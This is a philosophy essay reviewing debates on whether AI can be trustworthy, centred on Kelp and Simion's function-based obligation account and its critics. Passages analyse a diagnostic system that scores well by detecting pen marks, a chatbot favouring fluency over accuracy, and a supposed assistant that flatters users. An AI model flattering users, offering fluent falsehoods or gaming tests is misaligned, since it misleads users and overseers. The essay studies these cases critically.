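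Kelp and Simion also consider what follows if machines cannot betray anyone. People say they trust their own car because it is nearly new, well maintained and from a trustworthy brand, and that they distrust the neighbour's old wreck, which has not passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, all of them are mistaken about their own attitudes. Anyone who accepts this needs an error theory, which explains why so many people get it wrong, and Kelp and Simion count this against the view. Such usage is common, and Viehoff (2023) adds the examples of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route and not trusting a robot vacuum to clean the flat properly.

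This drawback is minor, however. Zanotti and colleagues point out that "trust" and "rely" are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech, so people can say they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. This makes intuitions about trusting AI hard to test. Durán and Pozzi call talk of trusting a car figurative, and if it is, the speakers aren't mistaken. Alberto Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, uses an example from Richard Holton that avoids the word "trust". A climber can either grab a rope or take a companion's hand. Even if both are equally reliable, the climber has additional reasons to take the hand. A sceptic can use "trust" for whatever those additional reasons involve, without objecting to how people talk about their cars.

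Kelp and Simion's example is also less clear than they suggest. A brand's trustworthiness is a fact about the company, so it is part of what Song would call the network.

Their most direct challenge to the betrayal test uses the motto of the United States, "In God we trust". Believers trust a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and who therefore could not betray them. If this is trust, then trust doesn't require a risk of betrayal. This is a good counterexample to the first step of Song's argument, but it doesn't show that trust is possible without goodwill, because God has perfect goodwill. A sceptic could also revise the test to say that we can trust only the sort of being whose failure would count as a betrayal if it happened, which would include God but exclude a car.

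### Responsibility and Ryan's warnings

Simion and Kelp say least about responsibility. In their 2023 paper, they mention Ryan only in a footnote, where they report his view that people should speak of reliance on AI and note that theirs is different. They do not mention him in their 2024 replies.

The obligation account implies an answer to Ryan's claim that only those who can bear blame can be trustworthy. Nobody blames a heart for failing to meet its functional obligations, so if such obligations are enough for trustworthiness, an AI can be trustworthy without being answerable for anything. But this replaces Ryan's normative account without refuting it. Parents who tell a babysitter "you should have been watching them" are holding the babysitter to account, while a cardiologist who says that a heart should be beating faster isn't holding the heart to account. Ryan can say that only the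 parents' kind of "should" is relevant to trust.

Ryan also warned that calling AI trustworthy anthropomorphises it, devalues trust between people and lets developers escape responsibility. The philosopher Rune Nyrup, another of the four commentators, answers the first charge by noting that people already describe products, data and statistical solutions as trustworthy. Fantasy novels are also full of trusty swords and steeds, and readers don't conclude that swords have feelings. Nyrup anticipates the objection that people are more likely to take the word literally when it describes AI, because AI takes over tasks that humans used to do, such as diagnosing tumours. He thinks this is a reason to develop better theories of trustworthiness, and that excluding AI would be arbitrary.

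His examples show that the word "trustworthy" can be harmless. They give less support to Simion and Kelp's stronger claim that a trustworthy AI is more than a reliable one, because "trustworthy data" may simply mean reliable data. People who see the word on a product could also still misunderstand it, since few of them will have read a theory of trustworthiness.

Nyrup observes that the obligation account does not lower the standard for people, because they usually have an obligation to take responsibility for what they do, while artefacts usually only have to work. This answers the worry that the definition devalues human trust, but it doesn't address Ryan's prediction that people will come to value one another's trust less.

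Kelp and Simion do not answer the warning about developers. They come closest at the end of their 2024 paper, where they separate the norms that apply to an AI from the moral norms that apply to its users. Moral norms govern whether people should use a system, how cautiously they should do so and whether they should modify it, but have no bearing on how trustworthy the system is. A hospital that installs unsuitable software therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the software is trustworthy.

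This keeps some responsibility with people but leaves open who answers for a failure. On the obligation account, a self-driving car that crashes because of faulty decision-making has breached an obligation of its own, and Ryan's carmaker could use that claim to defend itself in court. Simion and Kelp could respond that a car cannot take the blame any more than a heart can, so someone else must. They would still need a principle to identify that person. Durán and Pozzi list one possible source, Philip Nickel's view that people have normative expectations of an AI but those expectations fall on its designers.

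### Do people need to trust a good diagnostic system?

Kelp and Simion give a practical reply to Song's point about future AI. AI systems are already much better than doctors at diagnosing certain forms of cancer. If people do not trust these systems, their health will suffer, and the possibility that a later system might have a will does not help them. They infer that a theory of trustworthiness should allow AI to be trustworthy now, because it could then explain how trusting AI can be rational and might help persuade people to trust it. They add that telling patients to rely on the systems without trusting them won't work, since people may refuse to rely on what they do not trust.

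Trustworthy AI would be useful, but that does not show that AI is trustworthy. The argument also depends on what "trust" means in the claim about patients. A patient who refuses an AI's diagnosis probably doubts that it is accurate or that anyone has checked it. This patient lacks confidence, and Ryan grants that people can have confidence in AI. Good evidence about error rates could provide that confidence without a theory of trustworthiness. If the patient instead worries about who will take care of them when the software is wrong, Song's network account seems more helpful, because it directs their trust to the hospital.

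Simion and Willard-Kyle's work could strengthen the argument. They hold that people are entitled by default to trust others to do what the norms in force oblige them to do, unless there is reason for doubt. For example, drivers can trust a stranger to stop at a red light without evidence about that stranger. They mention that the underlying account of trustworthiness can be extended to AI, but their argument for default entitlement is about people. If the entitlement also held for AI, a patient could start out entitled to trust a diagnostic system to find tumours because such systems ought to find them.

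Their reasons do not carry over easily to AI. They argue that people generally comply with norms because everyone benefits from a social order in which others comply too, and because people who break norms face social penalties. A diagnostic system does not benefit from the social order and is not deterred by disapproval. A defender could appeal instead to history, since a kind of system with an etiological function has worked often enough to stay in use. But the first system of its kind has no such history, and its obligations come only from its design. Many failed inventions were also supposed to work, given their design, and nobody should trust them without evidence.

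### Trustworthy AI and merely reliable AI

Nicholas Carroll's *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, opposes trustworthy AI for a different reason from Ryan's. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, Carroll allows that engineers might one day build AI with goodwill, whether that means friendly feelings, the absence of ill will or a readiness to respond when people count on it. He thinks they should not, because even a robust disposition sometimes fails to show itself. An artificial nanny that usually cared about a child might one day start hating people, which would be a betrayal. A merely reliable nanny can only malfunction, as a bookshelf can, so families who use one are less vulnerable.

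Simion and Kelp's trustworthy nanny would need no feelings, so Carroll's argument is no reason to avoid building it. It could well be the same machine that he calls merely reliable. The remaining disagreement would be about how to describe its failures. If breaching a functional norm is enough for betrayal, as Kelp and Simion suggest, Carroll's merely reliable nanny can betray the family too.

This makes it hard to see what separates their trustworthy AI from AI that reliably performs its function. They need some difference, because they criticised official lists for capturing only reliability. One possible difference is that a trustworthy system must do its job in the way its design or history requires. Software might find tumours by detecting the pen marks that one hospital's radiologists leave on suspicious scans. It could have an excellent record at that hospital without being disposed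 to find tumours in unmarked scans. Another system might score well only because a technician quietly corrects its mistakes, much as George's parents made sure he looked after the dog.

Engineers who knew how either system got its results would not call it reliable, and would say that the tests were bad. The obligation account adds a view about which task a system has to be reliable at, so a manufacturer cannot excuse software that misses common tumours by pointing to its specification. Ryan could accept this and call the software unreliable for the purpose that matters to patients.

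## Objections to duties that come from functions

The obligation account allows for trustworthy AI only if functions create obligations and meeting those obligations is enough to make an AI trustworthy. The philosopher Dong-yong Choi disputes the first claim in *The Trustworthiness of AI*. Carter and Nyrup focus on the second, with examples of systems that do their jobs well and cause harm.

### Whether functions create obligations

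Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on spending her whole life navigating vehicles. She is good at it, and her skill has kept her alive. Navigating is what her designer intended her to do, and it explains why she still exists, much as it does for the AI in a car's GPS. Yet she has no obligation to navigate. (Strictly, she has only a design function because she is the first of her kind, but a long line of such people would have no obligation either.) Choi concludes that the GPS has no obligation to navigate, unless someone can explain why its case is different.

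Choi tries out several explanations on Simion and Kelp's behalf. Perhaps a GPS has the goal of navigating well, so that it would be irrational for it not to try, but this makes navigating rational, not obligatory. Another explanation borrows one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires robots to protect their own existence. A GPS that has to survive has to navigate, because navigating keeps it in existence. But this explanation needs a reason why the GPS has to survive. If the reason is that its makers programmed it to help people, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove, that programming creates obligations. If the reason is that the GPS is valuable in itself, an AI that would survive without working has no duty to work. Choi's last suggestion comes from virtue ethics. Humans ought to exercise their central capacities because that is part of living well, and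 perhaps the same is true of an AI. Simion and Kelp can't accept this, because they rejected Potter's account for assuming that AIs can have virtues.

Kelp and Simion reply that Choi has misdescribed their view. They hold that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A GPS that nobody installs and a GPS in a car that nobody drives both fail to guide anyone, but neither breaches an obligation, because the first is not in normal conditions and the second is not working at all.

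The reply clarifies the view but doesn't meet the objection. Suppose the engineered navigator is healthy and sitting beside a lost driver, but she would rather look out of the window than give directions. A GPS that stayed silent in the same situation would be malfunctioning. The reply doesn't explain why only the GPS would breach an obligation by staying silent.

Carter provides a better defence, although he is answering a different critic. This critic says that having obligations takes as much psychology as having goodwill, so the obligation account is just as anthropocentric as its rivals. Carter considers this uncharitable. Many human obligations do depend on human psychology, such as those that come from moral agreements, but Simion and Kelp need only the kind that a heart has. An AI has obligations of this kind if AIs have etiological functions and such functions create norms. Carter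 would grant both claims, so the critic would have to deny at least one of them.

A GPS that directs drivers into a river is plainly not working as it should, so functional norms do apply to it. But Choi can accept that there is a standard and deny that it amounts to an obligation. A person engineered to be a navigator can also fall short of her maker's standard, and that doesn't make her untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp therefore need to explain why functional norms affect the trustworthiness of machines but not of people. They could say that the navigator has a life of her own and can reject the purpose someone gave her, while a GPS has no other interests. That answer would work for a GPS, but it would make psychology relevant again, because an AI with interests of its own might not be bound by its function either.

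### Trustworthy systems that do harm

Carter's own objection concerns which functions count. Some AIs have what he calls a representational function, which is to represent things accurately. Examples include cancer-diagnosis systems and FaceNet, which identifies faces in images. Most AIs have other functions. Google DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to write code that solves practical problems, and YouTube optimised its recommender to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. When the video that best matches a viewer's interests differs from the one most likely to keep them watching, the system favours the second. Researchers have linked this to the recommender's tendency to suggest more conspiracy videos than one would expect from viewers' searches.

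If only representational functions create the relevant obligations, neither AlphaCode nor the recommender can be trustworthy, so the account can't distinguish a useful coding system from a source of conspiracy theories. If all functions create them, a recommender with the strongest possible disposition to keep people watching is maximally trustworthy. Carter finds both results unacceptable.

Nyrup objects to the second result too, and adds the example of credit scoring. Even if the training data are accurate and representative, a model can work less well for minorities. The most efficient way to raise its overall accuracy may be to fit the majority's pattern closely and treat small groups as noise. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 loan applicants belong to the majority, and a lender can choose between two models:

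| Share of correct predictions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,500 applicants) | 94% | 92% |
| Minority (500 applicants) | 70% | 90% |
| All applicants | 92.8% | 91.9% |

A lender who cares only about overall accuracy will choose Model A. If most lenders choose this way, overall accuracy explains why credit-scoring systems stay in use, so it is their etiological function. On the obligation account, Model A is then the more trustworthy of the two because it performs that function better.

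Nyrup considers whether fairness could be one of the functions. Only some designers intend it. People may also be more willing to accept unbiased systems, which would help explain why those systems still exist. He doubts this, because bias has only recently become a widespread concern and may not have slowed the spread of AI. He also thinks the argument is circular, since people should be able to use a theory of trustworthiness to decide what to trust, and they can't if it defines trustworthiness by what they already find convincing. A system that persuaded everyone it was unbiased would get credit for fairness even if it was biased.

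Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing the right thing, because it has no function of doing either. They also defend calling it a trustworthy recommender by comparing it to a trustworthy gang member. If the boss orders a killing, being disposed to carry it out swiftly counts towards being a trustworthy gang member, even though the killing is abhorrent.

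The first part of this reply doesn't distinguish the recommender from a pocket calculator, which isn't trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories either. Carter's complaint was that the recommender is untrustworthy in a way that a calculator is not.

The gang member shows that "trustworthy" need not be moral praise. But the boss can trust the gang member, while the intended victim would be foolish to do so. YouTube, not its viewers, is in the boss's position. Nyrup argues that the account works best for simple tools. Knives still exist because cutting helps the people who use them, so users can usually trust a knife that works properly. But many AI systems, such as those that find vulnerable people and show them advertisements for gambling sites, exist because they serve someone else's interests.

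Simion and Kelp could try to avoid this by specifying who has to benefit. They require only that an AI brings some benefit that helps explain why it still exists. If the benefit had to go to the people whose trust is in question, the recommender's function might be to find videos that viewers are glad to have watched, which it would often fail to do. But a credit scorer would then have one set of obligations when a lender trusts it and another when an applicant does, so the account would lose the advantage that an AI's obligations don't depend on who is asking about them.

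Nyrup also compares two recommender systems. The designers of the first wanted it to reduce polarisation as well as keep people engaged, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of the second cared only about engagement. The first falls short of one of its obligations while the second meets all of its own, so on this view the second seems more trustworthy. Nyrup thinks this is backwards, because any success in reducing polarisation should count in a system's favour.

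Kelp and Simion do not discuss this comparison. If they assess one task at a time, they can say that the first recommender is slightly trustworthy at reducing polarisation and the second is not at all. An overall comparison is more awkward for them, because the second recommender can't fail at a task that nobody gave it, much like the self-driving car without commitments that they used against Hawley. For cancer-diagnosis systems, the history of that kind of system supplied the obligation that the designers had left out, but recommenders have no comparable history of reducing polarisation.

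Kelp and Simion agree that people have a reason to be careful with the recommender, or to stop using it, because it promotes conspiracy theories. But they separate the moral norms for users from an AI's trustworthiness, so they don't think promoting these theories makes the recommender less trustworthy.

This position is consistent, but it weakens one attraction of the 2023 paper, its proposed explanation of why official lists of requirements include safety and justice. Simion and Kelp include such properties only where they help keep a kind of system in existence. Safety plausibly meets this condition in cancer diagnosis. If Nyrup is right about credit scoring, justice doesn't meet it there, although justice obviously matters in lending. Simion and Kelp could say that fairness is the lender's duty and doesn't belong on a list of what makes the software trustworthy, but they would then be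 correcting the official lists instead of explaining why justice is on them.

Regulation might narrow the gap. If a law removed biased scorers from the market, the remaining ones would have survived partly because they were fair, and fairness could become part of their etiological function. But unless their designers intended fairness, the systems would have no obligation to be fair until the law had been in force for some time, and people want to know before then whether a scorer is trustworthy.

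### Nyrup's alternative

Nyrup suspects that people who design and regulate AI often use "trustworthy" in a moral sense, wanting the public to trust a system only when it would be morally good to do so. He keeps the idea that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, but proposes a different source for those obligations. On his view, which he calls modest anthropocentrism, an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice, given how the AI changes that practice.

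He adopts the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of social practices as patterns of learned behaviour that let people coordinate and hold one another accountable through shared meanings. For example, telling someone that their biopsy came back positive is a diagnosis only if the right kind of person does it in the right setting. If it is a diagnosis, the speaker must have adequate evidence, and the patient gains access to certain resources.

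In modern Western medicine, diagnosis guides the distribution of healthcare and excuses ill people from some of the usual social and legal expectations. It also helps patients make their own decisions, because they need to understand their condition to consent to treatment or plan their lives. Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic AI that cannot explain its results. Nyrup sees no problem if the doctors still understand each patient's condition well enough to explain it. But if the doctors leave so much of the thinking to the AI that they lose this understanding, nobody can give patients the explanations they need, and the AI has an obligation to provide them.

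If an AI's duties come from its functions, the same software could be trustworthy in one hospital and untrustworthy in another. It could even become untrustworthy because the doctors changed their habits, which is odd if trustworthiness is meant to be a property of the AI. The view is anthropocentric because the AI inherits some of the obligations that a human in its role would have, but only modestly so, because the AI doesn't need consciousness or moral responsibility.

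Kelp and Simion doubt that appealing to social function helps with YouTube's recommender. If its social function is to recommend watchable content, it can fulfil that function perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that many practices partly serve unjust ends, and tentatively suggests a stricter definition, on which a social practice must benefit everyone or let people hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that recommending videos on YouTube might then not be a social practice. In that case, Nyrup's theory would give the recommender no obligations to breach.

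Kelp and Simion also consider a version on which moral norms apply to any AI that takes part in a social practice. They object that many artefacts take part in social practices. Limiting the norms to artefacts with human-like roles doesn't help, they argue, because factory machines have replaced human workers and it seems implausible that those machines are subject to moral norms.

This objection is weaker than the one about YouTube. Suppose a stamping press doesn't stop when a worker's hand is in the way. We can say that it should stop, and that the reason is moral, without thinking that the press is a moral agent. Simion and Kelp say that a heart should beat at a certain rate without assuming that it has a mind, so they can't say that moral considerations affect what a machine should do only if it has a mind. They could say that only the factory's owner has the moral duty, but they would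 need an argument for dividing norms between owners and machines in this way.

The YouTube objection points to a gap in Nyrup's proposal, which he calls a sketch and which doesn't say how to choose between different descriptions of a system's role. YouTube's recommender may be doing well if its role is to entertain people, but it is doing badly if its role is to inform the public.

### Doing more than duty requires

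Choi's other objection concerns supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires. If two devices are equally disposed to navigate vehicles but only one has an obligation to, Choi thinks the other is at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, because it does what it doesn't have to do. Under the obligation account, this doesn't count toward its trustworthiness.

Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents may reasonably prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. If it served more fruit instead, it might seem more trustworthy, but they say this is because moral and social norms already require nurseries to provide healthy food. They add that most philosophers who write about supererogation accept some kind of obligation to perform supererogatory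 acts.

The reply is convincing about nurseries but harder to apply to Choi's devices. Kelp and Simion deny that moral norms apply to AI, so they can't say the second device was meeting a moral obligation all along and would have to call it merely reliable. Choi also imagines an artificial general intelligence that acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings and uses them to help people in need. Its designers never intended this help, and the help doesn't explain why the system exists, so it doesn't count toward the system's trustworthiness on the obligation account.

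### The function of a general-purpose model

Choi's example raises the question of what function a general-purpose model has. Carter wrote in early 2023 that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for conversational fluency, and that it favoured fluency over accuracy when the two conflicted. If fluency were its only function, ChatGPT would breach no obligation by producing a fluent falsehood.

Neither of Simion and Kelp's papers on trustworthy AI discusses such assistants, so applying their definition to one goes beyond what Simion has claimed. The definition ties an AI's design function to its designers' intentions, and some developers now publish their intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness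 to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

If the document reflects what the designers intend, a model that makes up a source breaches an obligation, even if its answer is fluent. The model would also be obliged to minimise harm, simply because its designers want it to. Kelp and Simion could still say that moral norms don't apply to the model, but it would have functional obligations with much the same content.

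An AI's design obligations depend on what its developer intends it to do. If a company wanted its assistant only to keep people talking, the assistant would have no design obligation to be honest. If it did this job well, it might seem more trustworthy than an assistant that was meant to be honest but sometimes wasn't, as in Nyrup's comparison of the two recommenders. Some of a developer's aims may also serve the developer. The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

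A single design can also contain conflicting aims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), writes that the spec's five values often conflict. He quotes a passage saying that the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but should leave the choice to the user and not act on its own guess about what they would later prefer. Simion and Kelp have a rule for conflicts between design functions and etiological functions, but not for conflicts within a design. Anyone assessing the model would have to look for priorities in the spec, which includes a chain of command for deciding which instructions prevail.

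Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave and what it intends them to be like, and warns that they may not always turn out as intended. The obligation account allows for this, since an artefact can fail to perform its design function. But the document also uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". If Anthropic intends Claude only to act wisely, one can apply the account by looking at Claude's behaviour. If it intends Claude to be wise, the function itself may require the kind of psychology that Simion and Kelp wanted to leave out of their definition.

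An assistant's etiological function could override all of these intentions, because Simion and Kelp hold that etiological obligations prevail when they conflict with design obligations. If people keep using assistants because the answers are accurate, this history supports the designers' demand for honesty. But people may also keep using them partly because they enjoy being flattered. If that enjoyment counts as a benefit, flattery could be part of the etiological function, and an assistant that told users what they wanted to hear would meet its obligations even though its designers wanted it to be honest.
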